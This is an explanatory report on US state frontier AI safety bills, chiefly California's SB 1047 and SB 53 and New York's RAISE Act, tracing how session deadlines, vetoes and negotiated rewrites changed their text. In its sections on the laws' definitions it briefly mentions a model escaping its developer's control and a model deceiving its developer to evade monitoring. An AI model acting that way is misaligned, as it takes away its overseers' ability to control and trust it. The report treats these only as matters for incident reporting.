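# How legislative windows and precedent shape US state bills on frontier AI safety

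## What frontier AI safety bills contain and how a state bill becomes law

Frontier AI safety bills are proposals in US state legislatures that place duties on the companies training the most powerful artificial intelligence models. They are meant to prevent disasters on the scale of a biological attack prepared with a model's help. Congress has passed no law of this kind, so the binding rules come from the states. California enacted the first in September 2025, New York the second that December, and Illinois the third in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that was much more demanding than any of these laws.

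Frontier AI safety bills are rare. State legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, and 38 states together enacted roughly 100 laws, according to Jamison and Palacios Figueroa's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (2026). Most of the bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), the University of Florida's Public Utility Center sorted the year's bills by theme and counted 223 on government's own use of AI, 113 on consumer protection, 91 on labeling AI systems and their output, 72 on child safety, and 64 on deepfakes and biometrics.

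Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, a report for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, counted more narrowly, including only bills likely to affect companies that build or deploy AI. Of the 210 bills in 42 states that qualified, they classed 2.9 percent, or about six, as bills on frontier or foundation models. Another 5.4 percent fell into a related category, "AI safety," so the exact number depends on which bills one counts, but the two categories together make up less than a tenth of the total.

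Legislators' preference for familiar harms probably explains much of this. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa found that states regulated where harm is easy to see and rules are easy to enforce, as with fraud or sexual deepfakes. A frontier bill addresses a catastrophe that has not happened yet. It also places duties on the developer of a model, while most AI bills regulate the hospital, employer or advertiser using one.

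### Whom the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, set two thresholds that determine who has which obligations, and New York and Illinois use the same figures.

One threshold is the amount of computation used in training. A frontier model is a foundation model (an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. For scale, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, contained separate rules for computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

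The other threshold is revenue. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. To be a *large* frontier developer, a company must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the total, so a laboratory inside a big technology group qualifies through its parent's revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies the Illinois law covers.

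Because the threshold is based on revenue, a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's and still owe only the lighter duties. It would also avoid California's and New York's fines for failing to publish or report, which apply only to large frontier developers. SB 1047 would have covered such a company because it used training cost instead, with a floor of $100 million for a newly trained model. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators wrote that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

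In these laws, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as damage, and neither does harm from information that was already public in much the same form. The laws do not cover harms such as discrimination in hiring.

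### What a bill can require of a developer

**Safety framework.** A large frontier developer must publish and follow a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten subjects the document must cover, including the capability levels at which the company would treat a model as dangerous, the precautions it would then take, the protection of model weights (the numbers set by training, which a thief would need to copy the model), and the dangers of using a model internally before release. The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

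No official has to approve the thresholds a company picks, but the company violates the law if it departs from its own framework. The duty is therefore only as demanding as the framework the company writes. California and New York also don't explicitly require any particular test, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. SB 1047 had an outside standard, under which the protections in a company's protocol had to be good enough, if carried out, to satisfy a duty of reasonable care against severe harm.

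Every frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** on or before the day it releases a new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A company can put all this in the "system card" that developers commonly publish with a new model, so some may have little extra work. Summaries of assessments of internal use go confidentially to a state office instead, by default every three months.

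Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. California gives them 15 days. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) gives them 72 hours, and so does Illinois, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

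The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft of weights once it demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm.

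**Whistleblower protection.** SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who warn the authorities, or responsible people inside the company, about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees rely on California's general whistleblower statute. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

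In an **independent audit**, an outside party checks whether the developer complies with its framework and the law, whereas in a third-party evaluation, outsiders test the model itself. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026. Illinois's is the only enacted law that requires them, starting in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

**Ban on releasing unsafe models.** SB 1047 prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Such harm included mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain no such ban, but they can still have a weaker version of its effect, because a company must keep any promise in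 its framework not to release a model above some danger level.

**Shutdown capability.** SB 1047 also required developers, before they began training, to have a way to stop the training run, the model, and all copies and derivatives under their control. Critics called this technically difficult and a threat to open-source development, though the phrase "controlled by a developer" seems to exclude copies that strangers had already downloaded. CSIS, a think tank, compared nine frontier AI frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and found the requirement in none of the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

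California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and allow up to 3 million for later ones. These sums are small for the companies concerned, since 1 million dollars is 0.2 percent of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large." SB 1047 capped its main penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but this penalty applied only where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model with a 100-million-dollar training run, the caps would be 10 million and 30 million dollars.

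**Liability for harm.** A penalty punishes a breach of the act, while liability makes the developer pay for the damage. SB 1047 allowed the attorney general to recover monetary and punitive damages. The later laws provide only for penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws state that they create no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue under them. Injured people can still bring ordinary negligence claims. Some states have addressed those claims in separate bills, including two from California in 2025 that Gluck and colleagues describe. AB 316, which the legislature passed, bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. SB 813 proposed to let developers use a certified outside audit as a defense in civil lawsuits.

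### From introduction to signature

State procedures differ in detail, but the main stages are similar, and different people can change a bill's text at each one. California's SB 53 went through these stages in just under nine months, from January 7 to September 29, 2025, according to the dates in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53*.

*Introduction.* The legislator who files the bill decides its initial contents. Outside organizations often help write it. An analysis by California Legislature staff names three behind SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

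A *policy committee*, a small group of members responsible for the subject, holds a hearing on the bill. It can reject the bill or require amendments before passing it. In the California Assembly, committee amendments to SB 53 added a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final text does not include it.

*Spending committee.* Bills that cost the state money then go to a second committee, called Appropriations in California. Its formal role is to review the budget, but it can also amend a bill or let it die. It puts costly bills on a "suspense file" and decides on them together at a later hearing. The committee voted 7 to 0 to place SB 1047 on the suspense file on May 6, 2024 (LegiScan, *CA SB1047*).

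*Floor votes.* Next the whole chamber votes, and members can still propose amendments. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 on May 28, 2025. The process then repeated in the Assembly, where new committees and members could change the bill. The Assembly passed it by 45 to 7 on September 12. Before that vote, late amendments had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another California Legislature analysis.

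Both chambers have to pass identical text. If the second chamber changes the bill, the first votes on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. If it refuses, a conference committee with members from both chambers can negotiate a joint text. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the Senate accepted the Assembly's version on September 13 by 29 votes to 8. The bill's earlier text had drawn no votes against it in May.

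The governor signs the bill or vetoes it. California's governor cannot rewrite a bill's policy provisions, so he or she can influence the wording only by negotiating earlier. New York's governor can also bargain after the legislature has voted, signing the bill in return for agreed changes that legislators then pass as a second bill, called a chapter amendment. New York lawmakers approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor had until the end of the year to act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

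After a bill becomes law, agencies can sometimes fill in the details. New York's act lets the state's financial regulator write rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer," and the legislature must pass another bill to change them.

| Bill | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | September 29, 2024 |
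| California SB 53 | Signed | September 29, 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed | December 19, 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed | July 6, 2026 |

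## Legislative windows and what changes when time is short

A bill can pass only while its legislature is in session, and in practice only while enough people in power want it to. The session's length, committee deadlines, and adjournment date set the formal window. The political window depends on attention and political will. It has no published dates, and legislators can misjudge when it will open and how long it will last.

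The best-known account of political windows is political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people working on federal health and transportation policy. Kingdon described three processes that run more or less independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem government should deal with, perhaps after a disaster or an alarming report. Specialists develop proposals, sometimes years before anyone in power has a use for them. Politics shifts with elections, the public mood and campaigns by organized groups. When a problem becomes pressing or the politics change, a window opens, and people with a proposal ready, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, can push it through. They have to act quickly because attention soon moves on.

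California's legislative window was open in the first half of 2025, but a broad frontier AI law looked politically infeasible. Senator Scott Wiener, whose SB 1047 had been vetoed, was carrying SB 53, then mostly a whistleblower bill. Some safety advocates were disappointed by how little it required, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). In June, an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened after the veto published its final report, which favored transparency and incident reporting. Around the start of July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium that would have blocked most state AI laws. On July 8, Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill for frontier developers.

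Kingdon's scheme fits this sequence well, though it is loose enough to fit most successful laws after the fact. The experts' report restated the problem and supplied a proposal, the Senate vote removed a political obstacle, and Wiener was the policy entrepreneur. MultiState wrote only that the report "perhaps gave the green light", and that caution seems right.

The reverse was true in October 2024, when interest was high but no bill could have passed, however much support it had. Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047 while declaring that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he was publicly asking for some kind of law. But the legislature had finished its two-year session at the end of August, and the next one did not convene until December 2.

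Kingdon's theory is about why a subject gets serious attention. It is much less useful for explaining which clauses survive the last two weeks of a session, where the calendar matters more.

### How much time legislatures have

| State | Regular session | After the closing date | Unfinished bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 45 days, January to early March | The constitution ends the session | Lapse every year |
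| Colorado | 120 days, January to early May | The constitution ends the session | Lapse every year |
| Illinois | January to May 31 | New laws normally wait until the next June 1 to take effect | Carry over into the second year of a two-year term |
| New York | January to early or mid-June | Leaders set the date themselves and can call members back | Carry over into the second year |
| California | January to mid-September in odd years, to August 31 in even years | Chambers can waive some deadlines by vote | Carry over from odd years to even years |

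In Illinois, a simple majority can still pass a bill after May 31, but the law cannot take effect until June 1 of the following year unless three-fifths of each chamber agree to an earlier date. The three-fifths threshold is 71 votes instead of 60 in the House and 36 instead of 30 in the Senate.

These differences are large compared with the time a frontier bill has needed. SB 53 took 249 days from introduction to final vote, more than twice the length of a Colorado session. Even the period after its July expansion lasted 67 days, three weeks longer than Utah's entire session. If a political window opened in mid-February, a Utah sponsor would have perhaps three weeks left and would probably have to start from someone else's text.

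Legislative windows differ in what happens when a bill misses the deadline, as well as in length. In Colorado or Utah, the bill dies and its sponsor has to start again the next year. Because California's SB 53 was introduced in an odd year, its sponsor could in principle have held it over until January 2026. SB 1047's sponsor didn't have that option in August 2024.

### SB 53 from July to September 2025

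The July 8 text required large developers to publish safety protocols and transparency reports and to report critical incidents. A week later the bill became stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the July 16 hearing, describes the amendments the committee added. Developers would have to state which capability levels they considered dangerous and disclose when a model exceeded them. They would also have to disclose whether they could shut a model down and warn the authorities of an imminent threat within 24 hours. The committee added penalties, which the July 8 text had left blank, and yearly audits, which the legislature later deleted. But it exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare start-ups.

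Nobody in either chamber had voted against the bill at any stage from March to July, according to the legislature's action log as reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The log records the July 16 committee vote as 9 to 0, while LegiScan and later staff analyses record it as 10 to 0. Most of the votes, including the Senate's floor vote in May, were on the narrower whistleblower version.

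#### The suspense file

By then the Assembly was very busy. The California Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2025) counts 864 Senate bills introduced that year, of which the Senate had passed 600 by September 5. Most of the 600 needed the Assembly's approval before mid-September, and the Assembly also had its own members' bills to finish.

The Appropriations Committee uses its suspense file to reduce the number of bills that move forward. Members decide in private before the hearing, where they announce the outcomes but usually not the reasons. The committee put SB 53 on the file on August 20, then took it off on August 29 and approved an amended version by 11 votes to 1.

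The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) lists 261 bills for that day, including SB 53. The committee stopped about 70 of them: it held about 55 in committee, which normally kills a bill, and made 16 into "two-year bills" that could return in 2026. More than half of the roughly 190 surviving bills advanced only with amendments, so it was ordinary for SB 53 to be amended.

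The committee listed two changes to SB 53, deleting the audit requirement and raising the revenue threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million. The entries for many other bills use the phrase "author's amendments," meaning changes the bill's author had proposed or accepted. SB 53's entry lacks that phrase, which suggests that the committee imposed the changes on Wiener, although he may have agreed to them beforehand.

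#### The last two weeks

A much larger rewrite followed on the Assembly floor on September 5. Because the new text differed so much from what the policy committee had approved in July, the Assembly sent the bill back to that committee on September 8. The next day, the Assembly suspended the joint rule on advance notice of hearings. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1 on September 11. On September 12, the Assembly suspended another rule, took both the second and third readings, and passed the bill. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version on September 13.

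Published counts of the Assembly vote differ. The action log lists 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting, which adds up to the chamber's 80 seats. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, reported 57 to 7. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives 45 to 7, but its staff noted that the roll call was not yet available. That figure was therefore provisional, and 59 to 7 should replace it.

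Both rounds of cuts fell on deadline days. August 29 was the last day for spending committees to release bills, and September 5 was the last day for ordinary floor amendments. But leaders can usually extend the time for a bill by a day or two if they want it badly enough. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) for September 12 and 13 shows the Senate voting 28 to 8 to waive the amendment deadline for one of Wiener's other bills, on research bonds. It also shows the Assembly passing bills on September 13, a day after the official close.

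### What changed in the text

| Provision | July text | September 5 text | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Weaker |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | Stricter |
| Theft or alteration of model weights | Report every case | Report only if death or injury results | Weaker |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and others | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Weaker |
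| Revenue of a large developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million | Weaker |
| Frontier developers below the revenue threshold | No duties | Short transparency report and incident reports | Stricter |
| Risk assessments of internal model use | Published by the company | Sent to the state in confidence | Weaker |
| Power to redefine who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on an agency's advice | Weaker |

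Of the changes to the bill, the lower casualty threshold most clearly made it stricter. That change can be traced to a committee hearing, where Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, told Wiener that a hundred people seemed like a lot and suggested they keep discussing it. The number later fell to 50. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the drafters "had to pick a number."

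Other edits to the same definition may have partly offset the effect of lowering the casualty threshold. In the July 8 text, the 100 casualties could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct." The September text counts only a single incident, so a string of smaller attacks by the same group might never reach the threshold. The July text also covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack." The final wording requires the model to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight, which seems to exclude a skilled hacker using a model as an assistant. It is hard to say whether the final definition covers more disasters than the July one, and the answer depends on which kind of disaster one expects.

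The change on stolen weights is probably the most serious loss. The July text required developers to report any unauthorized access to the weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups that formally backed the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. If the state learns of the theft only after someone has died or been hurt, the report comes too late to prevent that harm. The September text similarly narrowed the clauses on loss of control and on deceptive models. The July text had still covered a loss of control that damaged only property.

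Staff pointed out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) that removing contractors from whistleblower coverage left outside auditors and red-teamers (testers who try to make a model misbehave) without protection under the act. Developers often hire such people for this work, and they were perhaps the best placed to notice trouble.

The final version of SB 53 cut the maximum penalty for the worst violations by 90 percent, but on paper it raised the maximum for the most minor ones from $10,000 to $1 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the August version had tiers with caps from $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the risk of harm and on whether the developer knew it was breaking the law. The final version has one cap of $1 million and makes the amount depend on the severity of the violation.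 Business groups complained that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine.

The bill's $1 million penalty is for breaking the act's rules, not for causing deaths. The San Francisco Public Press misread the bill when it divided $1 million by 50 casualties and got a price of $20,000 per life.

### Does a short window weaken a bill?

It is tempting to blame the calendar for all this. The argument runs roughly as follows.

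1. Near a deadline, a few negotiators settle the text in private, and open hearings matter less.
2. Other legislators, outside groups and the press have too little time to study the changes and object to them.
3. The sponsor loses the bill if the deadline passes, while opponents lose nothing by waiting, so the sponsor gives up provisions to get it through.
4. The bill that passes is therefore weaker than it would have been with more time.

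There is good evidence that bargaining took place in private. Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The discussions left no public record of who asked for what. In an interview four days after the final vote, Wiener could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, his office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions."

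It is less clear that the deadline caused the secrecy. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents were making their case mostly in Wiener's office, whereas in 2024 they had loudly attacked SB 1047 in public. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with technology companies before the Appropriations vote. Lobbyists talk to sponsors in private all year, so a session three months longer would have given them more meetings without necessarily making those meetings more public.

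The short timeline weakened scrutiny of the bill. Staff on the privacy committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, since the amendments had gone into print late the previous week. Parts of the staff analyses were also out of date. The first floor analysis of the new text, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), included a trade group's objection to a $100 million threshold that was no longer in the bill. It also said the bill let the attorney general redefine which companies it covered, a power that the September 5 amendments had removed. The Senate's own analysis repeated that claim just before the final vote, so a senator who relied on it would have been partly misinformed about the bill.

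The late changes did get a hearing, however. The committee's 29-page analysis of September 11 lists thirteen ways the legislature had narrowed the bill since July. A constitutional amendment that voters approved in 2016 also requires a California bill to be public in its final form for 72 hours before the vote that passes it, and SB 53's final text had been public for a week. People could find out what the legislature had cut, but they had trouble finding out why, and by then it was too late to do much about it.

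The claim that Wiener traded provisions for passage is the weakest part of the argument, at least if it means that he needed the votes. The bill got 59 votes in the Assembly, where it needed 41, and 29 in the Senate, where it needed 21. Some members may have voted yes only because of the cuts, but the margins were wide, and no member of either chamber had opposed the bill before August 29. If Wiener made the cuts in exchange for something, it was more likely the Appropriations Committee's permission to proceed or the governor's signature.

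Wiener could also have waited, since 16 other bills on the suspense list became two-year bills that same day. Time was arguably still short, but more because Congress might act than because of California's legislative calendar. Just after the legislature adjourned, MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz considered a federal moratorium on state AI rules still alive. A bill held until 2026 might have come up after Congress had barred states from acting.

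#### Rival explanations

Cost explains little about the amendments, although it is the official reason for the suspense file. In August the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, with eight new staff positions. The amendments moved most of that work to the Office of Emergency Services, where the legislature's staff expected that it might again cost in the low millions of dollars a year. Deleting the audits could not have saved the state much either, since developers would have paid for them and the attorney general would have received only summaries.

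Fear of a second veto explains more than the shortage of time does. Newsom had already vetoed one of Wiener's bills, his office took part in the September talks, and even a large majority could not guarantee his signature. This fear also explains the biggest retreat from SB 1047, which happened before time was short. Wiener summed up the difference as "No liability" when he announced the July text. That text also omitted the ban on releasing unsafe models and the mandatory shutdown capability. The September cuts were modest compared with those omissions.

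Fear of a veto explains some of the September changes better than others. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 ignored smaller developers, and MultiState read the new light duties for all frontier developers as Wiener's answer. But raising the revenue threshold did the opposite, since it freed companies earning between $100 million and $500 million from the heavier duties. The governor's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Newsom may have wanted changes that he never put in writing, since he had also worried publicly about California's competitiveness. However, fear of a veto is a weak explanation if it relies on unwritten wishes, because it could then account for any amendment.

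The legislature's staff attributed the changes since July to industry pressure, writing in the September 11 analysis that they were meant "to address opposition concerns." Pressure and deadlines can work together, and SB 53 alone doesn't show whether opponents would have won the same concessions in April or won them only because Wiener was running out of days. New York's governor obtained her changes to the RAISE Act after the legislature had voted, when no session deadline was pressing on the bill's sponsors, so a frontier bill can evidently lose provisions even without a shortage of time.

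#### Do deadlines make opponents settle?

Defenders of deadlines reply that deadlines put pressure on both sides. An opponent who expects a bill to pass has a reason to accept a tolerable version while the text can still be changed. Without a deadline, bargaining could continue until little of the bill remained.

If this is read as a prediction that opponents will drop their opposition, it did poorly. The revised floor analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) shows that the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations thanked Wiener for the September amendments but kept their position of "oppose unless amended." They had gained a tenfold cut in the maximum penalty and given up nothing in return.

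It did better as a claim about stopping the bargaining. The trade groups still wanted a 60-day period in which companies could fix violations without a fine, more flexible incident deadlines, and the removal of the special whistleblower rules. They got none of these, because the legislature did not amend the bill again after September 5. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with California's rules. The final text is much narrower, allowing the state to recognize federal standards only for incident reporting, and only if they are at least as strict as its own. With the legislature due to adjourn on September 12 and the 72-hour rule in force, any further concession would have needed new text in print by about September 9, so the deadline that had encouraged the cuts on August 29 and September 5 then protected the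 remaining provisions.

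## How governors change bills through vetoes and negotiated rewrites

Once California's two chambers have agreed on a bill's text, nobody can change it, and the governor has to accept or reject it. In New York, the governor can still negotiate changes with legislative leaders after both chambers have passed a bill. The legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, 77 days after Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it 190 days later, after legislative leaders had agreed to replace almost the entire text.

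Bargaining resumes after a bill passes because its sponsors still need the governor's consent. In both states a two-thirds vote of each chamber can override a veto, but legislatures rarely try, and California's has not overridden one in decades. A governor can use this leverage in three ways.

With a **veto**, the governor rejects the whole bill, usually with a written explanation. The sponsor then has to start again.

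In a **veto threat**, the governor makes it known that she will reject the bill unless it changes. This works only while someone can still amend the text, and it often leaves no public record. A sponsor who remembers an earlier veto may also give up provisions without a threat.

With New York's **chapter amendment**, the governor signs a bill in return for legislators' promise to pass a second bill changing it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reported that Hochul had done this with roughly one in seven bills sent to her, more than any previous governor. No law requires the legislature to keep such a promise, but it has never broken one, presumably because members expect the governor to retaliate against their later bills.

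New York's governor also has unusual control over timing. The state constitution gives her 10 days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or 30 days if the legislature is out of session. But that period starts only when the legislature delivers the bill, and by custom the legislature waits until she asks for it. In 2023, lawmakers passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June, and Hochul waited until late December to request the bill and veto it.

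### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

SB 1047 would have required more of developers than any state frontier law enacted since. Besides the release ban, shutdown capability, yearly audits and liability for damages, the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), contained several less famous requirements that SB 53 and New York's final law left out:

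- Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers were using.
- A chief technology officer or more senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement about the harm a model could do and the risk that the company's precautions would fail.
- Developers could not have used contracts to shift their liability onto customers. Courts could have looked past a corporate structure that a developer had set up unreasonably to avoid paying.
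- A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, open-source developers, academics, and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, would have approved yearly updates to the computing thresholds.

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this might give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, applying the same strict standards to critical decisions and to "the most basic functions." He wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence about where AI systems were heading and could keep pace with the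 technology.

Newsom did not dispute that the state should act. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 poorly predicted what he would sign. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It does not cover small, specialized models, and its requirements are the same whether a hospital uses a model for diagnosis or a teenager uses it for homework. SB 1047 was arguably more adaptable, since a state agency could have updated its thresholds every year, while the legislature must pass another law to change SB 53's.

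The main difference between the two bills is that SB 53 demands much less. It drops SB 1047's release ban, shutdown requirement and damages, although Newsom had not criticized any of these by name. In his defense, a badly drawn threshold does less harm when the duties attached to it are light. But it seems more likely that he thought SB 1047 too burdensome for an industry he was proud of. Early in his veto message, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement."

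The veto of SB 1047 delayed California's first frontier AI law by exactly a year, until SB 53 was signed on September 29, 2025. The delay was smaller in one respect, because SB 1047's main penalties would have applied only from January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect.

### The California working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom also named three experts to help the state develop guardrails for generative AI (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group circulated a draft in March 2025, took comments, and published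 its final report on June 17.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state requires developers to publish information about their safety practices, since they know the most about their own models, and makes sure that others can check their claims. To support those checks, the report favored whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and legal safe harbors for outside evaluators. It also recommended a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release, because even well-designed safety policies will not prevent every accident.

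The group's definition of evidence was probably the most useful part for a legislator. Bommasani and colleagues argued that in so young a field, evidence includes modeling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons, as well as harm that has already occurred. An opponent could have read Newsom's statement that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science" as a demand to wait until models had caused visible damage, but the group rejected that reading. It also warned that early policy choices tend to persist, using the development of the internet as an example.

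Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill three weeks after the report came out. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in their September analysis that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations."

SB 53's publication duties, incident reports and whistleblower rules all correspond to the experts' recommendations, but the bill did less to implement their recommendations on verification. It makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require developers to use any, and it gives the evaluators no safe harbor. The legislature also deleted the audit requirement. The experts had wanted a way to adapt the thresholds over time, but SB 53 provides only for yearly recommendations to the legislature.

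It is hard to say how much the report contributed to SB 53. Wiener's bill already protected whistleblowers before the final report came out, and a transparency bill was an obvious next step after the governor had rejected a stricter one. The report's larger effect was probably political, since it let Newsom sign a bill that followed advice he had commissioned. The California Governor's Office (2025) included a joint statement from Li, Cuéllar and Chayes in its signing announcement.

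### The rewrite of the RAISE Act

Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. The version that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, which Newsom later signed. It required large developers to write and publish a safety and security protocol, put "appropriate safeguards" in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

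The legislature had already weakened the bill. MultiState reported that amendments had removed its audit requirements and whistleblower protections, and that Bores's office believed New York's labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

Hochul called up the bill on December 8, which gave her until December 19 to decide, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*. She then sent legislators a draft that crossed out their entire text and replaced it with language taken nearly word for word from SB 53. Issie Lapowsky, reporting for Transformer, quoted a source who understood the message as "Take it or leave it." MultiState later reported that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill if the legislature refused her draft.

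Legislative leaders refused a straight copy of California's SB 53, and for several days a veto looked likely. Their refusal was credible because a copy would have given them little. SB 53 regulates the company itself, so large developers already had to follow its rules. A copy would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish violations too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

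A veto would also have been awkward for Hochul, because it would have left New York without a frontier AI law while her spokesperson was telling reporters that the state's approach "should be a model for the nation." The obvious compromise was California's text plus a few provisions it lacked, and the two sides agreed on roughly that.

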